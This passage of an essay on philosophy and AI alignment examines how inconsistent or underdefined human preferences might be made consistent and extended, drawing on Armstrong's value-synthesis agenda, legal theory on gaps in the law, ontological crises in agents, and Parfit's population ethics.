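Under the agenda, the AI would identify partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. It would then extend each preference to every possible world, put them all on a common scale and add them up, using the person's preferences about her own preferences to adjust the weights. Armstrong says this constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. He wants a utility function mainly because he expects inconsistent preferences to keep changing until they become stable, and he would rather start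 with a decent stable set than leave the outcome to drift. He accepts that the procedure involves many arbitrary choices, but he hopes any reasonable version would at least avoid disasters, because the sum would include strong preferences against them, such as a preference against everyone being killed.

Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, sympathises with the aim but thinks the plan has too many hand-designed parts. He points out that image recognition researchers spent years building in features that humans could understand, then got better results from much larger models with almost no such features built in. He particularly distrusts the step in which preferences about preferences adjust the weights, since people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous if anyone followed them.

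The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned how the AI could extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. He values positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. People try to settle such questions by doing philosophy, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could settle them. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, though he assigned the problem to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. He also wondered whether the AI needed to complete the partial preferences before combining them.

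This objection is central because the method fills gaps in the preferences by extending them. In a discussion below his post, Steiner points out that a set of examples never determines by itself how to generalise beyond them. The system's design or training has to settle that. Joe's answers about bacon fit many attitudes to surgery, so an algorithm that picks one is adding something that his answers don't contain.

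Wei Dai also worried, in response to an earlier post in the same project, that the method assumes there are no moral facts. If total utilitarianism were true, for example, a synthesis that gave it only a small share of the world's resources would be a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that he would defer to anyone with a compelling case for a particular moral theory, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would find such a case. He also accepts that a faithful synthesis of an evil person's preferences would be evil.

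### The nearest consistent ranking

A less ambitious approach is to make a person's preferences consistent while changing them as little as possible. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, represents preferences as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from A to B if the person prefers A to B. This makes circles and missing arrows easy to see. A program then searches for the complete ranking without ties that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows.

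Ines's circle has arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. To get the ranking A, B, C, she makes two changes: she deletes the arrow from C to A and adds one from A to C. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also take two changes each, while the other three take four. So three rankings tie for closest, the same three she had at the start. If she includes the houseboat, she needs three more arrows wherever she ranks it, which leaves twelve rankings tied at five changes.

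Smallest change does better when a single preference conflicts with many others. Suppose someone's preferences among four flats fit the ranking W, X, Y, Z, except that she prefers Z to W. Every circle in her preferences includes that arrow, so reversing it removes them all, and no other ranking is as close. This gives her a reason to suspect that preference. But the method counts arrows without considering how strongly she feels, so it would reverse her preference for Z over W even if that were the only one of the six she really cared about.

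Unique repairs also seem to be rare. niplav ran the program on every possible graph with up to four options and on random samples of larger ones. Only about one in eighteen of the four-option graphs had a single nearest ranking. The average number of rankings tied for nearest grew from 3.9 with three options to 9.4 with four, about 21 with five and about 40 with six. Six options can be ranked in 720 ways, so the preferences still exclude most rankings. People's preferences are presumably more orderly than random arrows, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem.

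### Finding a simpler value

People also simplify their own values, often without counting anything. *Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) describes how a human or artificial mind might do this. The mind starts with habits that particular contexts trigger. It later develops a general ability to solve problems, which it uses to work out what goal each habit serves. If two of these goals serve a further goal, it adopts the further goal and drops the original two. Ruthenis calls this *value compilation*. For example, a man who grew up rich may love expensive cars and silk pillows, and conclude that he really values status. He would then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, a trade that would have made no sense to him as a child.

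The result depends on the order of a person's experiences. Suppose someone likes looking at spiders and reading about them, but wants to run away when one is near. If she lives where spiders are rare, she mostly reads about them, and combines her first two reactions into "I like spiders". After she moves to a country full of spiders, she may revise this to liking them from a distance, or treat her fear as an exception and suppress it. If she had met spiders regularly from the start, she might have decided that they were quite interesting but too frightening.

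Compilation discards the original goals, so a mistake can mean losing something important. If the rich man liked his pillows partly because they were soft, the champagne won't make up for them. Ruthenis thinks people can sometimes return to their original goals. Someone who loses her faith can ask what it gave her, perhaps a purpose or a community, and look for that elsewhere. But she can do this only if she remembers the original goals or can work them out.

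In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which begins with much the same intuitions as other moral views but replaces most of them with a concern for welfare. He sees a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, the wish to keep the values one already has. People make this trade-off differently in different areas. They often feel a need to systematise their moral opinions but rarely their taste in food.

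Here, too, a person can lose something she cared about. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo also describes how an agent that has brought all but one of its values under a single principle might drop the remaining one for the sake of simplicity, because it now looks disproportionately complicated.

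In the comments on Ngo's post, Ruthenis, who had by then moved away from the compilation model, asked why anyone would make such a change. If a person ultimately cares about three things, and a simpler value W produces exactly those three, replacing them with W changes nothing. If W produces something else, she has no reason to adopt it, except as a shortcut that she regularly checks against what she cares about. Ruthenis suspects that people drift towards broader values because they forget that these were only shortcuts.

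Ngo replied that keeping the original values also has a drawback, because they are underdefined in many cases. Someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may not know what counts as lying. Simplifying their values gives them answers, but may also change those values a lot. Ruthenis thought this exaggerated the problem, since people with conflicting rules hesitate and then choose one, which shows what they value more.

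But what someone does after hesitating may depend on the wording or her mood, as it did in the experiments, so it is weak evidence of what she values more. Ngo is right that unsystematic values leave gaps, but that doesn't answer Ruthenis's question, because wanting an answer isn't a reason to accept the one W gives. If honesty and kindness conflict, a person might rather leave some cases undecided than settle them all by giving up honesty.

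Another commenter suggested that she could add exceptions instead, such as "in this situation, kindness comes first". Chess players' rules also become finer and gain special cases as the players improve. Somebody objected that chess players can judge an exception by whether it helps them win. In ethics, a person has to judge the exceptions by the same values that conflicted.

### Keeping the contexts

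Such exceptions make the context part of the ranking, whereas a graph like niplav's can't represent someone whose preference between two options changes with what else is on offer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) ranks values only within a context. By its definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second there. The first may clarify what was important about the second, or balance the second against something else.

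They tested this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and discussed with a chatbot what a good answer should take into account. Participants then read short stories about people who had moved from one value to another and said whether those people had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values and labelled it with the context. They ended up with 85 values and 100 arrows. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own value was in a fair position.

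The graph contained only one small circle, which the researchers left out. They have no method for resolving circles, but suggest voting or giving different people different models. Finding only one is encouraging, but the graph compares less than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. With so few comparisons, circles have little opportunity to form. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that the stories could have influenced the answers, because a language model wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

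Labelling values with contexts works for a chatbot, which can follow one value when it comforts someone and another when it explains a law. It doesn't help Ines, who compared the flats on three occasions but has to rent just one.

Ines could instead treat the three occasions as voters and look for a fair way to combine their rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is that the ranking of two options mustn't depend on how anyone ranks the others. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) relaxes these conditions so that context can count, and derives unique ways of combining preferences. It applies them to a single person's well-being over time, among other things. But its definition of context specifies which other options and preferences matter,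 so she would have to decide that first.

Taking context into account can also overturn unanimous comparisons, which Bernheim and Rangel treated as safe. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a case in which two moral theories agree but combining them gives the opposite verdict. A firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The country is under blockade, so many diabetics may die without the insulin. The two theories are act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which applies established rules where they exist and judges by consequences where they don't. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule in favour of saving the patient, but no rule about insulin.

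| | Initial credence | Score for left room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Both theories favour the left room. If the robot weights their scores by its credence in each theory, the left room gets (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.2 and the right room gets 1.2.

But the robot has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable, while the rule about saving lives is easy to apply. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply each credence by a reliability factor, which is 1 for the two-level theory's verdict on the right room and 0.1 for the other three verdicts. They then rescale each room's credences to add up to 1. The credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but become about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right room, which raises the right room's score to 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61. The robot saves the patient,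 although both theories ranked the insulin higher.

Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, every department of a university admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. But the department figures are the better guide to how the university treated women, so the comparison might be a reason to trust the two theories rather than the total.

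The reversal also depends on where the two-level theory's scale has its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of that theory's scores, the gap between them stays the same. With the original credences, the left room's overall score is still 1.0 higher. But with the adjusted credences, the left room now scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot saves the insulin, even though nothing about the fire, the blockade or its computer has changed. Szabo and Modgil could reply that a score of zero has a definite moral meaning, but they leave open how the theories should assign their scores.

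Saving the patient still makes some sense, because the robot can't be confident that the blockade will last. It could account for this by lowering the insulin's score under each theory, and the two theories might then no longer agree.

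## Situations no rule or preference was made for: legal gaps, willing slaves and copied minds

The firefighting robot had a rule about rescuing patients but none about insulin, and Joe had firm opinions about bacon but none about liposuction. Judges face the same difficulty when no statute covers a dispute. The Argentine philosophers of law Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined this kind of gap exactly in *Normative Systems* (1971), and a lawyer can use their definition to check a set of rules case by case.

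### Eight cases and a missing rule

One of their examples comes from Argentine property law. Suppose Tomás is living in a house that belongs to Rosa, and he transfers it to Vera as if it were his own. Does Vera have to give it back to Rosa? According to Navarro and Rodríguez's *Legal Indeterminacy* (2014), the method begins by fixing a universe of discourse, which here contains every situation where someone holds real estate she got from a person who didn't own it. The lawyer then lists the features the legal system treats as relevant. According to Rodríguez's *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (1999), the Argentine Civil Code used three: whether the person transferring the property acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether she paid.

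Each property is either present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. To illustrate how a gap can arise, suppose there are three simple rules: Vera must return the house if (A) she acted in bad faith, (B) Tomás acted in bad faith, or (C) she paid nothing.

| Case | Tomás in good faith | Vera in good faith | Vera paid | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | none |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | C |
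| 3 | yes | no | yes | A |
| 4 | yes | no | no | A, C |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | B |
| 6 | no | yes | no | B, C |
| 7 | no | no | yes | A, B |
| 8 | no | no | no | A, B, C |

A system is complete if it assigns every case a solution, which means settling whether Vera must return the house, must not return it, or may do either. The real Code had rules for various combinations but none for case 1, where everyone was honest and Vera paid. (The table can also expose contradictions. If rule C let Vera keep the house, cases 4, 6 and 8 would each have two conflicting solutions.)

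Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguish such gaps from two problems that judges can have even when the rules are complete. A judge may have no way to find out whether Vera knew the house was Rosa's, or may know what she did but find it unclear whether it counts as good faith.

### What is not forbidden is permitted

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that legal systems can't have gaps, because whatever the law does not forbid, it permits. In case 1, no rule forbids Vera from keeping the house, so she may keep it.

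Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permitted" has two meanings. An act is *weakly* permitted if the system contains no norm forbidding it, and *strongly* permitted if the system contains a norm that allows it. In the weak sense, Kelsen's principle means only that an act is not forbidden if it is not forbidden, so it is true of every legal system, including one full of gaps. In the strong sense, the principle does rule out gaps, but it is true only of systems that contain a norm permitting everything they don't forbid. A legislature can pass such a norm, but it doesn't follow from logic.

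As Rodríguez points out, weak permission implies strong permission only in a complete system. Kelsen therefore can't treat the two as the same in an argument for completeness.

Joseph Raz, who compared the lawyer with the clarinettist, also denies that silence in the law leaves a gap. Navarro (2024) examines his argument in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*. Raz accepts that the law can be indeterminate where its terms are vague or its reasons conflict. But if someone claims a right to a service and no law gives him that right, Raz thinks that he doesn't have it and that the judge should decide for the other party. Raz considers the closure rule behind this an analytic truth, true because of what its words mean.

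Navarro objects that an analytic truth can't settle a dispute, just as "it will rain or it won't" can't serve as a weather forecast. A duty on courts to reject unsupported claims would settle it, but that duty has to come from legislation or legal practice. Many courts probably have such a practice, so Raz may often be right about who wins. Even then, it isn't obvious how to apply that practice to case 1. No rule requires Vera to return the house Rosa claims, but no rule gives it to Vera either, so someone still has to decide which of them needs the support of a rule.

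*Mind the (legal) gap* (Barca, 2020) discusses a more recent defence of the closure principle, according to which it expresses a true and widely shared belief. This could explain why a particular legal system has no gaps, but people under another system could lack the belief.

A legislature could also close the system by giving the property back to its owner in every case that no other rule covers. Both closure rules keep all the existing rules, so the existing rules give no reason to choose one over the other, as with the completions of Hanna's ranking. A ban on everything that no rule expressly permits would work less well, because in case 1 it would forbid Vera to keep the house and also forbid her to return it.

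### A fourth property

Suppose the legislature fills the gap by letting Vera keep the house in case 1, which makes the system complete. Then suppose Tomás moved in while Rosa was in a coma. With this extra property there are 16 cases, and the rules still give a solution in all of them because they ignore comas. But many people would think that Rosa's coma should matter.

Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an *axiological gap*. The system has a solution for the case, but an inadequate one, because the lawmakers overlooked a property that should have been relevant. Whether it should have been is a value judgement, so nobody can find an axiological gap by checking the table. But a new property can also make a complete system incomplete. If a court decides that the rule for case 1 doesn't apply to owners in comas, without replacing it, those owners fall into an ordinary gap.

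Alchourrón and Bulygin give the example of a German case from 1927. A doctor had performed an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The criminal code punished abortion without exceptions, but the court acquitted him, reasoning that the code had a gap and that an article on emergencies could fill it. Alchourrón and Bulygin disagree, because the article covered only dangers to the person acting or a relative. They think the code clearly required punishment and the judges found that unjust.

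Judges often defend such decisions by appealing to what the lawmakers would have wanted if they had thought of the case. Rodríguez thinks this is sometimes a genuine reconstruction. A law in Bologna set severe punishments for shedding blood in the streets, and the jurist Pufendorf said it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there. The lawmakers would surely have agreed. But claims about what they would have wanted are hard to prove, and Rodríguez warns that jurists can use them to disguise their own values. Theories of idealised preference depend on the same kind of claim, and most of their cases are harder than the surgeon's.

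### A toy car in the park

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), explained why lawmakers can't avoid the problem by drafting more carefully. He said that rules have an *open texture*, meaning that they apply clearly to familiar cases but uncertainly to borderline ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a family car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

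Hart's explanation is that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. In his park example, they wanted quiet and were willing to exclude ordinary cars to get it, but they had never considered whether they wanted it at the expense of children with toy cars. A judge can't look up their aim on that point, because they hadn't formed one. Hart concluded that judges have discretion in such cases.

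Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases usually have right answers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man who murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance, citing the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin considered such principles part of the law. He imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who finds the principles that best fit and justify all the statutes and precedents and applies them to the new case.

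Dworkin also had a logical argument against legal positivism, the view that law depends on social sources such as statutes and rulings. Navarro gives Raz's reconstruction of it. Let p be a legal statement, such as "Vera must return the house", and let S(p) mean that a source supports p:

1. p ↔ S(p), according to the positivist.
2. ¬p ↔ S(¬p), by applying the same rule to the denial of p.
3. ¬p ↔ ¬S(p), from step 1.
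4. ¬S(p) ↔ S(¬p), from steps 2 and 3.

So whenever no source supports a claim, some source supports its denial, which is false in case 1. Raz answers that a judge in an unregulated case doesn't need a source for ¬p, because she uses her own discretion. The argument also seems to rely on the ambiguity that Alchourrón and Bulygin found in "permitted". A norm that lets Vera keep the house needs a source, but the mere absence of a duty to return it doesn't.

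Dworkin's account of Hercules is more persuasive than this argument. Hercules's method resembles wide reflective equilibrium, with settled law as the starting point, and it could well give a single answer in the murderer's case. In case 1, he has to weigh protecting owners against protecting honest buyers. Two sets of principles might fit the law equally well, as two theories sometimes tied in the computer models. Dworkin thought ties would be very rare in a legal system with many statutes and precedents. That may be true of law, but a person reflecting on a new moral question has far less settled material to work from.

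### Two presidents and one constitution

Armstrong uses a constitutional crisis to introduce the moral version of the problem. In the winter of 1860–61, southern states began declaring that they had left the United States. Armstrong thinks the constitution seemed to rule out secession but didn't settle whether a president could act to prevent it, because the question had never come up. President James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to do so. Armstrong considers Lincoln's position somewhat compatible with the precedents, but they could have been extended in other ways.

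The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports in 1863 by five votes to four. In 1869, after the North won the Civil War, it ruled that Texas had never legally left the Union. Dworkin could say the judges found an answer that had been there all along, but a court sitting after a southern victory might have found a different one.

### Willing slaves, copied minds and a vanished country

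Armstrong calls a situation morally underdefined if people's values don't determine what would be better in it, even if the facts are clear. When a commenter objected that the universe is always in some precise state, Armstrong agreed but said that our moral intuitions are underdefined.

One of Armstrong's examples is a species that wants to be enslaved, like the house-elves in the *Harry Potter* books. Ordinary objections to slavery combine several concerns, including freedom, suffering and respect for what people want. These concerns usually support each other, but they can conflict when the slave is willing. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong says there is no point in freeing slaves who want to serve. It is much less clear whether anyone should change the species so that it wants freedom, and whether gentle manipulation would be better than force. Some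 preferences are unaffected, since most of us would still be sure that we didn't want to be slaves ourselves.

Another example is a technology that copies human minds into computers imperfectly. It could save people from death, but the copies might have subtly altered personalities, or they might lose each memory after a year and have to look up their past in recordings. People who want to survive usually want their body, memory and character to continue together, and may never have considered which of these they care about most. Copying would also unsettle political values. If someone made a thousand copies of himself before an election, "one person, one vote" could mean that he and his copies get one vote between them or a thousand and one.

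Some underdefined situations have already happened. Armstrong imagines a Croatian communist in the 1990s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist and puts his country above all others. While Yugoslavia was united, he could serve Croatia, Yugoslavia and communism together. Once it broke up, Croatia was neither communist nor part of Yugoslavia, and he had to work out what he had meant by "my country", though he may not have meant anything definite.

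Armstrong thinks most preferences are like this (*Go west, young man!*, 2020). People explore their surroundings, form a mental map, and develop strong preferences about the things on it. He compares them to a young man whose dying parent gives him an incomplete map, a compass and the instruction to go west. To the parent, the west meant adventure and possible riches, and neither of them knows the world is round. The instruction is clear at first, but as the young man reaches the edge of the map, it becomes less and less clear what would count as following it.

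### What a rich man wants if he is poor

One might hope to settle such questions by asking what a person would prefer in the new situation, but this has more than one meaning. Suppose Felix is rich, and we want to know whether he prefers saving or spending if he is poor. Armstrong distinguishes three answers:

- If Felix were poor, he would put spending first.
- Felix now says that if he were poor, he would put saving first.
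- Felix now says that if he were poor, he would ask his personal accountant for advice.

We can discard the third, because it rests on a mistake about what being poor is like. Felix doesn't have the first preference, tempting as it is, and may never have it. It could also depend on whether he lost his money through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. A machine responsible for satisfying his preferences could then choose how he became poor, and so influence which preferences it had to satisfy. Felix does have the second preference, but acting on it might force a poor Felix to live by the opinions of a rich man who knew nothing about poverty.

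The choice matters more for copied minds. A copy with an altered personality might be delighted with the change, and the willing slave is designed to be content. Considering only people's later preferences would allow skilful brainwashing, as did requiring a procedure to ratify itself. Considering only their present preferences would stop them learning from the new situation. Armstrong doesn't identify either as the true preference. He hopes for a method of combining preferences that gives an acceptable result whichever kind it favours.

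### Where moral theories part

Scott Alexander, in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), offers an explanation of why familiar cases give so little guidance about strange ones. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Related measures of happiness also diverge at the top. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin American countries rank highest in surveys of positive emotion.

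Suppose Anna and Ben both learned the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. Without realising it, Anna gives satisfaction with life a weight of 0.6 and pleasant feelings 0.4, while Ben does the reverse. The scores here are invented:

| | Satisfaction | Pleasant feelings | Anna's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millionaire | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
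| Prisoner | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Finn | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Costa Rican | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Anna and Ben agree about the millionaire and the prisoner, but Anna thinks the Finn is happier than the Costa Rican, and Ben disagrees. The examples they learned from can't show whose idea of happiness is right.

Alexander thinks moral theories mostly agree in ordinary cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Taken to its extreme, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious theory might have everyone spend all their time singing praise. Many people have never chosen one theory. They want to follow all of them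 at once, so when the theories diverge, every theory's conclusion seems terrible to them.

In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong notes that moralities based on honour, guilt, religion or welfare share many conclusions but rest on incompatible or incomparable concepts.

Alexander exaggerates how far people agree about ordinary life. People have argued for centuries about abortion, eating animals and how much the rich owe the poor. But his explanation doesn't depend on complete agreement, because it requires only that several theories fit a person's judgements about familiar cases roughly equally well.

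### Goals that no longer refer to anything

In Alexander's examples, people still understand the question, but a change in someone's picture of the world can also remove the things her goals were about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for artificial agents, using *ontology* to mean an agent's model of what the world contains. If a programmer defines an agent's goal by the movement of atoms and the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the agent can't tell which states achieve the goal.

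De Blanc translates the new model back into the old one. A function φ matches each state x in the new model O₁ with one state in the old model O₀, or with several, each assigned a probability. U already gives a value to every state in O₀, so U(φ(x)) gives a value to x. De Blanc chooses φ, along with a translation in the other direction, so that the two models' predictions of the effects of actions and of the agent's observations match as closely as possible.

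He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. The best translation his program found matches each new end with the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divides the new middle square between the old second and third squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end gets a value of 1 and the other squares get 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

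That goal was easy to translate because the new corridor also has a right-hand end. If the agent had instead wanted to be in the left half of the old corridor (the first two of its four squares), the same translation would give the five new squares values of 1, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle square would count as about half a success, although the agent never had a view on whether the middle belongs to the left half. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

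In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and it crashes because its goal requires a list of objects such as coins. Dai suggests that people face a similar problem. They think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and they treat pain almost as a label attached to a person, but a list of particles contains no such labels. In practice, people keep their everyday picture and add physics where it helps. Dai doubts that this would still work in a world with a vast number of copies of the same mind, or with minds that have merged into groups. He also considers the possibility that there is no principled way to translate people's values from their everyday picture into a new one.

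One commenter replied that learning about atoms had never stopped him eating apples. Apples are easy to recognise in a world of atoms, because almost any sensible translation picks out the same objects. Deciding when a foetus can feel pain, or whether an insect can, is harder, and it is already a practical question. Another commenter thought there would be too many acceptable translations rather than none. Requiring only that the robot still collects coins in an ordinary house leaves open what it should do almost everywhere else. People also seem more likely to have too many acceptable translations than none, because their values work well enough in ordinary life to rule out many translations but not enough to leave only one.

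### Defaults and analogies

A person could try to close her moral system the way a legislature closes a legal one, by adopting the default that whatever her values don't forbid is permitted. This would immediately give her a total moral system, though like the earlier rule about keeping promises, it wouldn't rank any outcomes. It would also permit her to create a species of willing slaves if her objections to slavery didn't cover them.

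Such a default is reasonable when little is at stake. But Armstrong stresses that underdefined situations can combine a huge possible benefit with a huge possible loss. Copying everyone into computers might end death, or it might replace humanity with something that only resembles it. Another of his examples is the repugnant conclusion, which concerns enormous populations with lives barely worth living. In such cases, knowing that no existing value forbids either choice is not very reassuring.

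Extending old values by analogy at least takes account of what the new case is like. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong explains that some concepts have one clear successor when people's understanding of the world changes. A car painted a new colour is still a car, and he sees no real alternative to the way physicists adapted the idea of mass to relativity. Other concepts have several, such as the everyday idea of temperature, which led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel.

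His favourite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He admits that the result seems to contradict the original meaning of the words, but thinks a relatively straight line connects the two. Campaigners at Seneca Falls in 1848 extended the principle by appealing to the reasons for equality, and declared that "all men and women are created equal". In 1857, however, the Supreme Court went by what the writers of the original sentence had intended, and read it as excluding black people. Most people now think the campaigners were plainly right, but they judge this by moral views that the campaigners helped to spread.

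Analogy can also change a value while seeming to preserve it. Many people learn as children that the sick deserve sympathy, and later wonder whether this applies to obesity. One way to answer is to ask whether blaming people for obesity does any good, rather than whether it is a disease. Armstrong finds this compelling, but points out that it relies on a different principle, that one shouldn't hurt people for no benefit. Someone who valued sympathy for the sick in its own right loses something, like the utilitarian who gave up honesty. Armstrong thinks it would be acceptable for people to lose some of their tangled values, as long as they notice when they are doing it.

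### Staying away

Armstrong proposes avoiding ambiguous situations where possible. If the ideas behind a strong preference normally go together but no longer do in some possible future, that future should start with a penalty. By this standard, robots without consciousness are better than willing slaves, and meat grown in a vat is better than livestock that want people to eat them. Not creating willing slaves also avoids the question of how to treat them. The penalty doesn't apply to every unfamiliar future. One with spaceships and ordinary human relationships is morally close to the present, and Armstrong considers ancient China more distant from us than *Star Wars*.

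A commenter argued that the penalty protects against errors in estimating value. Suppose ten strange futures are all worth 0, but a person's estimate of each is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. She also knows of a familiar future worth 10. If she picks the future with the highest estimate, she will get 0 instead of 10 unless all ten estimates are too low, which happens about once in a thousand times. A penalty of more than 10 points on every strange future would lead her to pick the familiar one.

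This is a good reason for caution if she doesn't know what the strange futures are worth, but a weaker one if their worth is underdefined, because then there may be no true value for her estimate to exceed. A reply to Alexander suggests a rule that doesn't assume a true value. She would adjust the competing moral theories so that they roughly agree about familiar cases, then choose the future whose lowest score under any theory is highest. If staying as we are scores 10 on both of two theories, this rule rejects a future that scores 1,000 on one and −1,000 on the other, but accepts a reform that scores 12 and 11. As with the fully informed advisers, the result depends heavily on which theories she includes.

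Armstrong acknowledges that his penalty is a bias towards the status quo, and that it partly overrides a person's preferences, since she may not share the wish to avoid strange situations. One commenter tested the bias by reversing it, imagining a world where everyone is happier than we are and lives in harmony, but nobody can conceive of liberty. We might refuse to move to that world, but its inhabitants, if they applied the same penalty, would also refuse to move to ours. Armstrong answers that he is trying to work out the values of actual people, so their present values have a special place. The commenter came to agree that some bias was justified. But the bias makes the verdict depend on where a person starts, even if both groups know the same facts.

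The same penalty could have protected some bad institutions. A man in 1750 whose ideas of order and duty all assumed slavery might have found a society without it morally unintelligible, and rated it lower for that reason. Armstrong allows other preferences to outweigh the penalty, and mentions changes in attitudes to sex and gender that a person might come to accept on reflection. This would help the man in 1750 only if he had a competing preference, such as a strong concern about cruelty.

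Avoiding these situations can also do harm. A dying woman who refuses an imperfect copy avoids the question of whether it would be her, but she dies. Armstrong asks whether people should accept a greater risk of human extinction to prevent morally ambiguous futures, and recognises that the means, such as heavy-handed AI intervention, might be more dangerous than the futures themselves.

Sometimes a situation can't be avoided because it has already arrived. The Croatian nationalist couldn't keep Yugoslavia together by refusing to think about its collapse. If somebody else had created the willing slaves, leaving them alone would also be a choice about them. Lincoln couldn't wait for the constitution to become clearer, because doing nothing would have let the southern states leave, as Buchanan's reading of it required.

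## Large populations with lives barely worth living: convictions that cannot all be kept

Willing slaves and copied minds are difficult cases because people's values give too little guidance about them. Population ethics compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well their lives go. People do have firm opinions about these outcomes, but the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some of those opinions contradict each other.

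### Three worlds

Suppose a number measures how well a whole life goes for the person living it. Lives above 0 are worth living, and lives below 0 are worse than nothing. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a version of Parfit's argument with the following three worlds, here with 100,000 times fewer people:

| World | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
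| A+ | The same 10 at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | The same 1,000 people as in A+, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ seems better than A because the original ten people are better off and the other 990 have lives worth living. Huemer calls the principle behind this step *Benign Addition*: making all existing people better off and also adding people with worthwhile lives is an improvement.

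Z seems better than A+, because its total and average welfare are higher and everyone has an equal share. Huemer calls the principle behind this judgment *Non-anti-egalitarianism*, since it could be false only if equality made things worse. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

Most people reject that. The argument works for any number of people in A, so for any population of very happy people, there is a better one whose members all have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Gustaf Arrhenius paraphrases Parfit's descriptions of such lives, which might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh the agony, or nothing better than potatoes and Muzak.

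The three convictions, A+ ≻ A, Z ≻ A+ and A ≻ Z, form a circle like Ines's. Ines made her comparisons on different occasions and in different moods, so she could look for one made under conditions she distrusted. But someone can hold all three of these convictions at once, calmly and after long thought.

### Five conditions

One could decide that the Repugnant Conclusion isn't so bad after all. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a theorem that still applies to people who do. He numbers welfare levels with integers, so that 0 is neutral and 1 is the lowest positive level. He assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive but allows it to have gaps. The theorem states that no such relation between populations satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

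- *Egalitarian Dominance*: If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is at level x and everyone in the second is below x, the first is better.
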